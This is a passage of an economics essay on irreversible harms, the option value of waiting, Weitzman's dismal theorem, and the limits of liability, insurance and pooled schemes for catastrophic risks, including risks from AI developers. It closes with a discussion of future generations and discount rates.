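Most prices start out somewhat wrong, and markets work because people can correct them. If the laundry pays the factory 70 a year to stop its smoke and then finds that clean air is worth only 50, it can let the contract lapse. If the fee for one of Krier's trucks is too low for the fumes it leaves on a family's street, the family's agent can raise the fee before the next truck arrives, so the family is underpaid for only one trip. Parties to a longer contract can renegotiate it, and a court can order a party to pay for damage beyond what the contract allows. These corrections all come after the mistake, so they help only if the thing at stake still exists or money can replace it.

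If a developer drains a marsh and the species that lived only there die out, no later payment can bring them back. The parties may learn that they undervalued the marsh, but by then they cannot correct the mistake. When a loss is irreversible, the price can reflect only what people knew when they signed, so the timing of the agreement matters a great deal.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer can build on a marsh and earn 10 in each of two periods, and the construction is irreversible. If the marsh is left alone, there is an even chance that it protects the town from floods, which would be worth 18 a period to the residents. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A survey at the end of the first period will show which is true.

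| Plan | Marsh proves valuable | Marsh proves worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preserve for good | 36 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 36 | 10 | 23 |

Waiting is better than building now or preserving, though building looks the better of those two. Waiting costs 1 on average, because the building would have earned 10 in the first period and the marsh yields only 9. Without the survey, someone who had waited would do best to build in the second period, for a total of 19. The survey raises that total to 23, so it is worth 4. Subtracting the cost of waiting leaves an advantage of 3 over building now. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the general rule that an irreversible investment is worth making only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting brings.

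Economists call the 4 an option value, or more strictly a quasi-option value. The idea goes back to two papers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy in such cases generally restricts the activity somewhat. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

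Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the developer could restore the marsh for less than 2, it would be better to build now and restore the marsh if the survey favoured it. If restoration cost between 2 and 8, it would be better to wait, though restoring the marsh would still be worthwhile if the developer had built on it by mistake. Above 8, nobody would restore it, because the marsh is worth only 8 a period more than the building.

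### Deals signed before the news

Suppose the developer owns the marsh and the residents bargain with him before the survey. Permanent preservation is worth 18 to them on average and he wants at least 20, so they make no deal and he builds. If the residents hold the right instead, they might sell him permission to build for 19, and each side would expect to gain 1. In both cases the parties end up with 20 between them when they could have had 23. This happens even though nobody held out or lied, because they considered only permanent arrangements and so gave up the option to decide after the survey.

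If the developer owns the marsh, a better contract would have the residents pay him 10 to leave it alone for the first period and give them the option to buy the second for 12. They would expect to gain 2 and he would expect to gain 1. The contract has to set the second price at the start. Otherwise the developer could wait for a favourable survey and demand nearly 18, and residents who foresaw this would not pay 10 for a first period worth only 9 to them.

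Private parties can therefore price the option correctly if they know that news is coming, agree on the odds, can enforce the later price, and include everyone who would gain from waiting. Owners seem to price it correctly when the option is entirely their own. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that investment decisions at Canadian copper mines fitted option theory, and it rejected the simpler rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed costs. A mine owner who waits benefits from what he learns. If residents own the marsh, however, a developer who privately suspects that the survey will favour keeping it has a reason to buy permission quickly, and residents who plan to move away have little reason to refuse him.

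AI agents could help draw up contracts with a pause and a fixed later price, which are too complicated for most neighbours to write themselves. But an agent that had learned only the price its user would accept for the marsh today would leave out such an option as easily as a person would.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The survey was valuable because everyone knew the odds and the possible losses. Insurers can estimate how often houses burn because there are many houses. But *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) points out that nobody can observe enough changes in the global climate to estimate their probability this way.

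The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result about losses of unknown size that he called the dismal theorem. It relies on a fat-tailed distribution of losses, in which the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 percent chance of warming by at least 4.5°C. The chance of warming by at least 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 under the thin-tailed distribution and 1 in 58 under the fat-tailed one.

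Weitzman derived the fat tail from limited knowledge. If people know how widely outcomes vary, they may be able to treat extreme ones as negligible. If they have to estimate the spread from finite data, they must allow that it may be larger than it looks, and this fattens the tail. More data makes the tail thinner but never removes it, unless people already had reason to rule out a very large spread.

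The theorem also assumes that people remain averse to risk however poor they become, and that losses have no known limit short of ruin. In the usual formula, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η) to someone who consumes *C*, where present consumption is 1 and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a person reduced to a hundredth of her present consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as she does now.

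Let *y* be the size of the loss on a logarithmic scale, so that *C* = e^(−*y*). Far out in the tail, the probability of a loss shrinks roughly like *y*^(−*m*), where *m* is larger the more people know. The value of an extra unit grows like e^(η*y*). Multiplying the two gives

e^(η*y*) / *y*^*m*

which grows without limit however large *m* is. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. A measure that reliably preserved a little consumption in the worst cases would be worth almost everything people have, and no finite price would be high enough for destroying that protection.

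Weitzman did not recommend spending everything on safety. He knew that he could remove the infinity by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall without ending life, and he did so. But the answer then depends on the floor. He derived it from λ, which extends the value of a statistical life to a whole civilisation and is measured in multiples of present consumption. With η at 2, the most a person would pay to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe is a share *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ) of her consumption. The same model also gives the least she would accept to bear the risk. For a risk of 0.5 percent:

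| λ | Most she would pay, as a share of consumption | Least she would accept, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 101% |
| 1,000 | 83% | No sum is enough |
| 10,000 | 98% | No sum is enough |

Weitzman thought 100 was about right for an individual life and that the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher. He thought no one could hope to know that figure more precisely than to within about a factor of ten, and noted that even estimates for an individual life vary widely.

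### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem's conditions were too strict for it to matter in most cases. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem would have society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. He also showed that in a simplified version with a power-law tail, the expected value diverges only if risk aversion exceeds 1 + *k*, where a lower *k* means a fatter tail.

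He estimated *k* from ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 percent. He noted that with *k* at 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun".

This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70 percent, which are the closest to catastrophe, his estimate of *k* was only about 2.4. That puts the threshold near 3.4, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck takes from the economic literature. The countries in the data could also trade with a world that had not collapsed. Nordhaus argued separately that ice-core evidence limits the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C, but Weitzman had already answered that this would not limit the damage, since nobody knows how such temperatures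 would affect human welfare.

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but denied that an extra unit of consumption could ever be infinitely valuable. Near-zero consumption usually means death, he argued, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at some level of consumption, its expected value is finite, and so is the willingness to pay for protection. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. In his model, warming by *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its present level. If an extra unit is worth 1 today, his formulas with η at 2 give these expected values:

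| Consumption at which the value of an extra unit stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of the present level | 11 | 9 |
| 1/16 | 13 | 17 |
| 1/101 | 13 | 63 |
| 1/1,001 | 13 | 298 |

Pindyck is right that a bound makes the value finite, and in the first row the thin tail gives the higher figure. But the last two rows use the floors that Weitzman's formula gives for λ of 100 and 1,000, and the fat-tailed value rises almost fivefold between them. The model does not determine which floor is correct. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details, and this sensitivity to the floor is the part of his argument that Pindyck's reply does not refute.

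### Negotiating over a guess

When the laundry bargained with the factory, each side knew its own value and hid it. If the size of a loss is unknown, the people at risk don't know their own value either. Suppose a laboratory asks a town to accept a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. A resident who believes λ is 100 would accept a payment slightly larger than her present consumption, while a neighbour who believes it is 1,000 would refuse any sum. Neither has reasoned badly, and honest reporting would not show which belief is right. An AI agent could calculate the price each belief implies, but it could not learn which is right from its user's past choices.

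If the harm is local and the laboratory can choose among many towns, it will tend to settle where residents' estimates of the danger are lowest, which may not be where the danger is lowest. Separate deals over separate dangers can also add up to more than society can pay. Pindyck imagines twelve potential catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much to avoid all twelve would take 120 percent of its income.

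Officials don't know the same floor either, and they would need it to set a tax equal to the expected damage, so the dismal theorem is as much a problem for Pigouvian taxes as for Coasean bargaining. But officials can limit an activity without setting a price for it. Pindyck argued that people should act on a near-existential threat if it has a significant probability and they can do something about it, without first settling a debate about utility functions. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be.

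### Size, uncertainty and correlation

Irreversibility often accompanies other features of catastrophes, but it is a separate problem. Felling an oak is irreversible, but its owner and a neighbour who likes the shade can agree on a price if each knows what the tree is worth to them. Large losses can be temporary. A study that Nordhaus cites found that consumption disasters in 24 relatively developed countries reduced consumption by an average of 30 percent and lasted six and a half years.

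Uncertainty alone is also manageable when people know the odds and the most they can lose. A homeowner doesn't know whether her house will burn down, but she can insure it. If a hundred houses each have an independent 1 percent chance of burning down each year, their owners can share the cost of about one fire a year. If the 1 percent risk is instead a flood that would destroy all hundred houses at once, the average loss is the same, but no owner can help the others in the year of the flood. The owners still know the odds and can rebuild, so the main obstacle is how much their insurers can pay.

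Weitzman similarly distinguished risks that affect a small part of what people have from those, such as climate change, that threaten all of it. His theorem concerns the second group and, unlike option value, does not depend on a chance to learn before acting. If no survey of the marsh were possible, waiting would have no option value, and building at once would be the better choice even though it is permanent.

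### Which way caution points

Many people turn the case for waiting into a precautionary principle, under which society should postpone an activity that might do irreversible harm until it knows more. Weitzman described his theorem as a strong form of such a principle for unlimited losses, but he asked whether taking it too literally would "freeze all progress".

The marsh example assumed that the developer would still be willing to build in the second period. If the chance that he stays is only *p*, waiting yields 18 + 5*p*, which is more than 20 only if *p* is above 0.4. If he leaves for good, the loss of the building is as permanent as the loss of the marsh would have been. Delay can also permanently end a vaccine project if its team will disperse without funding this year, and any deaths for lack of the vaccine are permanent losses too.

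Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and society can't recover money spent on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. Pindyck notes that these have opposite implications for policy. Climate change is slow enough to leave some time for learning, but Weitzman warned that warming lags centuries behind emissions, so society may learn about the damage too late to prevent it.

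Remedies for warming can have fat tails as well. Weitzman asked how the dangers of nuclear power or of deliberately cooling the planet compare with those of warming, and admitted that he had no full answer. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know something about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection. He listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, and conceded that ranking climate change above them might be little more than intuition.

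A pause is often easier to reverse than the activity it delays, since a legislature can lift a moratorium but cannot revive a species. This favours waiting when new information is likely to come soon and the opportunity will probably survive the delay. It does not favour giving up the activity for good. In the marsh example, waiting for the survey yields 3 more than building at once and 5 more than a permanent ban.

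## Injurers who cannot pay for the damage

People rarely bargain over accidents in advance. A chemical plant would have to agree on a price with everyone downwind for a leak that may never happen, and a driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian he might hit. Liability rules can substitute for these bargains. An injurer who expects to pay for all the damage he does has much the same reasons to be careful as if he had bought his victims' consent. He spends $1 on safety whenever that prevents more than $1 of expected damage, and he gives up an activity that earns less than the damage he expects it to cause.

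Under strict liability, the injurer pays for whatever damage he causes, while under negligence he pays only if he took less care than he should have. Strict liability already applies to some unusually dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he would treat the development of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

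### Damage larger than the injurer's wealth

Both rules depend on the injurer having enough money to pay damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he loses everything in either case.

Suppose a firm has $1 billion and runs a process with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. A safety system that halves this chance costs $50 million a year and prevents $500 million a year of expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the system saves it an expected half a percent of that, or $5 million a year, and the firm doesn't buy it.

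The firm may also run the process when it should not. Without the safety system, the process does $1 billion of expected harm a year, but the firm expects to pay only $10 million. It will therefore run the process even for a profit of $11 million before damages. Even with the safety system, the process costs society $550 million a year, so it is worth running only if it earns more than that.

Under strict liability, the firm would buy the system if it had more than $10 billion, because half a percent of $10 billion is $50 million. Under negligence, $5 billion would be enough, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability and so avoids the whole 1 percent chance of paying. Shavell proved in general that the negligence rule brings about proper care at lower levels of wealth. However, a firm that buys the system under that rule pays nothing for the remaining $500 million of expected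 harm, so it may still run a process whose total costs, including that harm, exceed its benefits.

Owners can deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by putting a dangerous process in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, and Shavell thought this would reduce risk if the parent can control the subsidiary. He also considered prison, which may deter people with too little money to fear a lawsuit but is costly for society.

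### Harms without a provable cause or a claimant

A wealthy injurer can also escape liability if nobody identifies him. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the injurer who is in court but has no money. If victims can trace only one in four of a rich polluter's spills, a court can restore his incentive to prevent them by awarding four times the damage, but a larger award has no effect on someone who is already losing everything.

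Victims may also know who created a risk but be unable to prove that it harmed them. Suppose a plant's fumes raise the number of cancers in a region from 100 to 110 a year. Each patient can show only a 9 percent chance that the plant caused her illness. A court that requires proof that the plant more likely than not caused the illness will reject all 110 claims, and the plant will pay nothing for the ten cancers it causes each year.

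Several companies may contribute to the same mistake by an AI system. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that loses millions, where the blame could fall on whoever designed the algorithm, supplied the data or set up the system. Courts can deal with some of these cases. SafeRent Solutions, whose software screened tenants, paid $2.3 million to settle a discrimination suit even though landlords had the final say. It would be much harder to prove that an AI system had given a terrorist one useful step towards a pathogen, especially if he had destroyed his records.

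Damages also require a working court, a surviving claimant and money that still has value. Even a firm with unlimited wealth would pay no damages for causing human extinction. Its owners would die too, which gives them a reason for caution, but a selfish owner would give no weight to the other eight billion deaths. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible.

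### Compulsory insurance

A firm that could cause $100 billion of harm might insure itself for that amount, but it has little reason to. Without the safety system, the fair premium would be $1 billion a year, which is everything the firm owns. About 99 percent of that premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

The law can require the firm to insure anyway. If the insurer can see whether the firm has the safety system, it will charge $500 million with the system and $1 billion without it. The firm then spends $50 million on the system to save $500 million in premiums. To stay open, it also has to earn more than the $550 million a year that the system and the insurance cost together, and the process should run only if it can earn that much.

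If the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions, it cannot base the premium on them, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance could then make accidents more likely, because an uninsured firm at least has its own assets to lose. Partial cover can have a similar effect. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $200,000 who could cause $1 million of damage. After paying a $30,000 premium for $500,000 of cover, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care. Insurers can check equipment more easily than habits. For example, they can verify that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but may not know how well the plant trains its operators.

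The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but it excludes some people who should be allowed to operate. Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but had an expected damage of about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million would exclude owners with less than that, even if they were willing and able to pay the $100,000. In the earlier example, a requirement of $100 billion would exclude all but the largest companies in the world.

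A legislature has to impose either requirement, choose the amount and pay someone to check that firms comply. Compulsory insurance also needs an insurer willing to sell it. In Shavell's model, insurers charge only the expected loss, a reasonable simplification for car accidents but not for catastrophes.

### Losses that arrive together

Correlated losses, such as a flood that destroys a hundred houses at once, are hard to insure, and the cost of holding enough money to pay them drives up the price of cover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim in any year. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, a year with more than twenty will occur less than once in 600 years, so an insurer with $200 million available can almost always pay.

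Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 1 percent is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it comes as a single $10 billion bill about once a century, and the insurer needs that much available. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for tying up the money, the insurer has to collect another $500 million a year, so its customers pay six times their expected loss. If the claims were independent, the same charge on $200 million would add only a tenth of the expected loss.

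According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the insurance industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that such claims might arise when an AI system repeats a mistake across a company's whole customer base before anyone notices, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one customer. Something comparable happened without AI in July 2024, when faulty software from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

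Insurers also lack a long record for estimating the 1 percent. Afroze notes that AI systems change so quickly that even last year's figures may be out of date. She adds that the companies with the weakest safeguards are the most eager to buy insurance, which makes it harder to set a fair price. When losses could be extremely large and nobody knows the odds, more capital may not be enough to make the risk insurable.

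### What insurers have done about AI

Most American commercial insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. It issued forms for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover ordinary claims by outsiders. One, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), withdraws cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when it arises out of generative AI. A broader form also excludes bodily injury and property damage, and a third applies to products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for tools to handle the new risk.

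The forms are optional, but many insurers want to be able to use them. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Some companies drafted their own wording. According to *The coverage gap*, W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion immediately. Customers have therefore lost less cover so far than the number of filings suggests.

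AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. Insurers also removed cyberattacks from general policies and later sold separate cover for them. Specialist AI policies already exist, but they are small and sometimes narrow. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

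In the filing for its stock-market listing, the AI developer Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such a document, but the small size of the policies on sale supports this warning. AI developers could not currently comply with a law requiring them to insure against catastrophe, because that insurance does not exist.

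### Punitive damages for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court might charge the injurer for the risk beforehand. Weil proposes this for cases where an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked.

Suppose another firm with $1 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. It also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a minor accident with the same causes, which would do $10 million of damage. The firm could pay only $1 billion after the catastrophe, leaving $99 billion unpaid. Because the minor accident is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, the court adds a hundredth of the unpaid amount, $990 million, to the award for the minor accident. The firm now risks losing $1 billion about once a century.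 A precaution that halves both chances saves the firm about $5 million a year, the same amount it saves society.

Punitive damages for the minor accident work only if it is common enough compared with the catastrophe. If it were only ten times as likely, the court would have to add $9.9 billion, which the firm does not have, so the firm can be judgment-proof against punitive damages too. Insurance may not cover them. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new Insurance Services Office form, proposed for January 2026, that lets insurers exclude punitive damages from general liability policies.

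A developer might also train its system to avoid the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits but leave the causes of a large failure in place. Weil acknowledges this risk and would allow the extra damages only when the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. This condition is sensible, but a judge would have to decide whether it held and then estimate the size and probability of an event that had not happened. An official setting Pigou's tax would need similar information, but would not have an actual accident to examine.

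The proposal also requires a change in the law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, Weil says that American law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He describes this account of existing law as mostly uncontested and his remedies as much more controversial. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for one of his talks, also lists strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities as parts of the scheme.

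### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He took the idea from American guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims owed by a bankrupt member. Each developer's share would depend on a measure of its riskiness, such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

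Suppose ten firms have $1 billion each, and one of them runs the process that could do $100 billion of harm. If all ten were liable for an accident, the victims would receive $10 billion instead of $1 billion. But the firm running the process would still lose at most $1 billion, so the $50 million safety system would still save it only $5 million. The system would save the other nine firms $45 million in total, so any added incentive to install it has to come from them. Together, the ten would only break even on a precaution that saves society $500 million, and they would have to agree on who paid for it when each rival would prefer the others to pay.

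Friedman expects the firms to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share their tools. This could be an advantage, because the firms know far more about their systems than a regulator does. But the measures he suggests for riskiness mostly reflect a firm's size, and a large developer that halved its chance of an accident might still owe the same share. Rivals may also be short of money at the same time, for example if the accident exposed a flaw in all their systems or led governments to shut the industry down.

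The scheme depends on a statute that binds every developer, including unwilling ones. Friedman would add an exemption from competition law so that rivals could make safety agreements without legal risk. He also points out that shared liability has little effect if courts rarely find the first firm liable.

### Shipping clubs

Shipowners have pooled large liabilities since 1855, when they founded the first protection and indemnity club. A year earlier, a British statute had exposed them to claims for injuries to crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property, which ordinary insurers did not want to cover. Twelve of these clubs, owned by their members, now cover over 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Agreements to share the excess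 raise the total cover to about $9 billion.

Clubs can deal with hidden carelessness better than a distant insurer. They inspect ships and set standards for training crews. Members who fall short pay higher fees or lose their cover. Afroze wants similar pools for companies that build or use AI in finance, health care and hiring. Each pool would keep the first $50 million of a claim, share the next $450 million with the others and buy reinsurance for the rest. Companies above a certain scale, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year, would have to join, because otherwise mainly the riskiest would. Like Friedman, she would need a legislature to compel membership and protect the pools from competition law.

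These pools could handle a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical system. They are less suited to catastrophe, because one collision at sea does not usually cause others, while a fault in a shared AI model could affect every member at once. A catastrophe could also cost far more than a pool can raise. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, almost 1,800 times what the shipping clubs could raise for a single claim.

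### The Price–Anderson Act

Some people in the insurance business have called for the American government to stand behind AI liability. It has done something similar for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act to limit what the industry would owe after an accident and to guarantee some compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money for an accident at a large reactor comes in layers:

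| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, for an overall total of about $16.3 billion |
| Damage above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise | Not fixed |

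The insurance is cheap for what it covers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or about 0.2 percent of the cover. The second layer works like Friedman's proposal, since every owner has $158 million at stake in every other owner's accident. But all reactors pay the same amount, so an owner cannot reduce his share by being careful. He also pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full sum would take more than six years to arrive.

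The first two layers grew from $12.8 billion with 102 reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2018) to $15.5 billion with 95 reactors in 2025. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion.

The Act also deals with part of the attribution problem. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Smaller cases are still hard to resolve. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) describes a suit by two sisters exposed to stored radioactive material. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case, leaving lower courts divided over whether a company can be liable despite following federal safety rules.

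Supporters say that the Act gives victims an assured payment, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might pay later or not at all. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is evidence for this. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the $140 million of primary cover then available. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

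Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents it might cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining damage.

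The reply about assured payment is a good defence of the pool. Without the pool, victims could sue a single utility for $90 billion and bankrupt it long before they were paid. But the reply does not justify the cap, since Congress could require the same pool and still let victims sue a rich owner for the rest. The industry says it will not build new reactors without limits on liability. If so, the risk above the cap matters to investors, as the critics claim.

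The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage, the expected damage above a $16.3 billion cap is about $740,000 a year, less than the site's insurance premium. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage above the cap is about $7.4 million a year.

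## Victims who cannot take part in a deal

A missing party is someone who bears a harm but cannot consent to it, refuse it, pay to prevent it or sue over it. Unlike the families who fled Three Mile Island, such a person cannot even give their name to an insurance adjuster.

Suppose a company wants to bury toxic waste in steel drums that will start to leak in 200 years. It offers the landowner a price, he accepts, and a court will enforce the contract. Negotiating cost them nothing, neither side lied or held out, and the company has plenty of money. But the people who will be drinking from nearby wells when the drums leak had no part in the deal, so the agreement is no evidence that the benefits of the burial outweigh its harms.

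### People who don't know, and animals

Some victims are missing from a deal only because they don't know they are being harmed. If the drums were leaking now, families might drink the water for years without knowing it, so they wouldn't ask for compensation. An AI agent that read water tests and medical studies could warn them. Krier expects agents to do something similar for people who lose out when homeowners block new housing, many of whom don't know what they are losing. Once people know, they can bargain like anyone else, with the usual problems of free riding and hidden values. However, the agent needs test results to read, and the company has a reason not to test the water. A law requiring it to run tests and publish the results may help more than a better agent.

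Better information helps animals less, because knowing more about what a pig or a whale feels might change how people treat it but would not enable it to accept or refuse an offer. A farmer protects his cow from trespassers because she is worth money to him, and may send her to slaughter for the same reason. Wild animals often have no owner. In *Liberty Property Environmentalism*, the law professor Carol Rose (2015) points out that the great bison herds were enormously valuable, but nobody could own a whole herd. Individuals could claim single animals, so they killed millions and the herds collapsed. A conservation group can buy land for the animals that remain, but its offer depends on what its donors will give, not on how much the animals stand to lose.

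### An entitlement that nobody can trade

Making negotiation cheaper does not help future people because they are not there to negotiate. Suppose the burial saves the company 100 and the leak will do 60 worth of harm to the residents of 2226, in comparable terms. If a property rule protects their water, the company cannot buy their permission at any price, so it has to give up the burial. Now suppose the harm will be 300 and the company has the right to bury waste. The residents would pay the company to stop, but they have no way to send the money. In both cases, the initial entitlement decides the outcome. It also did so in the factory example when a deal cost 50 to arrange, but there a lower cost would have solved the problem.

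The economist Daniel Bromley argued in 1989 that such cases depend on who holds the entitlement, because future generations cannot bid in today's markets. An economist who asks how much living people would pay to protect the wells has already assumed that the company may pollute them unless somebody pays. In *Entitlements, missing markets, and environmental uncertainty*, Bromley (1991) replied to criticism of this argument. He was right that the outcome depends on who holds the rights, but that does not settle who should hold them. An absolute veto for future generations would stop many large projects, since most will eventually hurt somebody, and later generations also inherit the roads and medicines.

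Some economists have tried to design a substitute for the payment that future generations cannot make to people today. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes a plan by Laurence Kotlikoff and his co-authors that combines a carbon tax with tax cuts for the first generations. Governments would borrow to fund the cuts, and later generations would repay the debt through higher taxes. In the model, every generation gains because the climate damage that later generations avoid is worth more than their extra taxes. But the model measures gains only in lifetime consumption and leaves out any direct enjoyment of nature. The plan also treats people today as entitled to emit, and it depends on a government that can tax people who never agreed to pay.

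### What a discount rate assumes

A liability rule would let the company bury the waste if it paid for the future damage now. The amount depends heavily on the discount rate. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss of *L* in *t* years is worth *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years is worth about $2.7 billion today at 3 percent and about $137 billion at 1 percent, about fifty times as much.

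One justification for discounting is that money can earn interest. If the company sets aside $2.7 billion and it grows at 3 percent a year after inflation, the residents of 2226 will have $1 trillion. The justification holds only if the fund keeps earning 3 percent for two centuries, nobody takes money out of it before then, and money can compensate for the loss, which excludes deaths. If the company pays the $2.7 billion to its shareholders instead, the residents bear the full loss.

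Another justification, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, does not need a fund. It sets the rate at

*r* = δ + η*g*

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per head and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, as in Weitzman's model. The remaining term, δ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. With δ at zero and η at 2, growth of 1.5 percent gives a discount rate of 3 percent, and growth of 0.5 percent gives 1 percent. The fifty-fold difference can therefore come entirely from a guess about growth. If people instead become poorer by 0.5 percent a year, the rate is −1 percent and the loss counts as about $7.5 trillion.

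Choosing δ, the annual rate at which future welfare is discounted, is an ethical decision. If δ is 1 percent, a person's welfare in 200 years counts for about a seventh of the same welfare today. A small discount for the chance that nobody will be alive by then is easier to defend than a discount for being born later.

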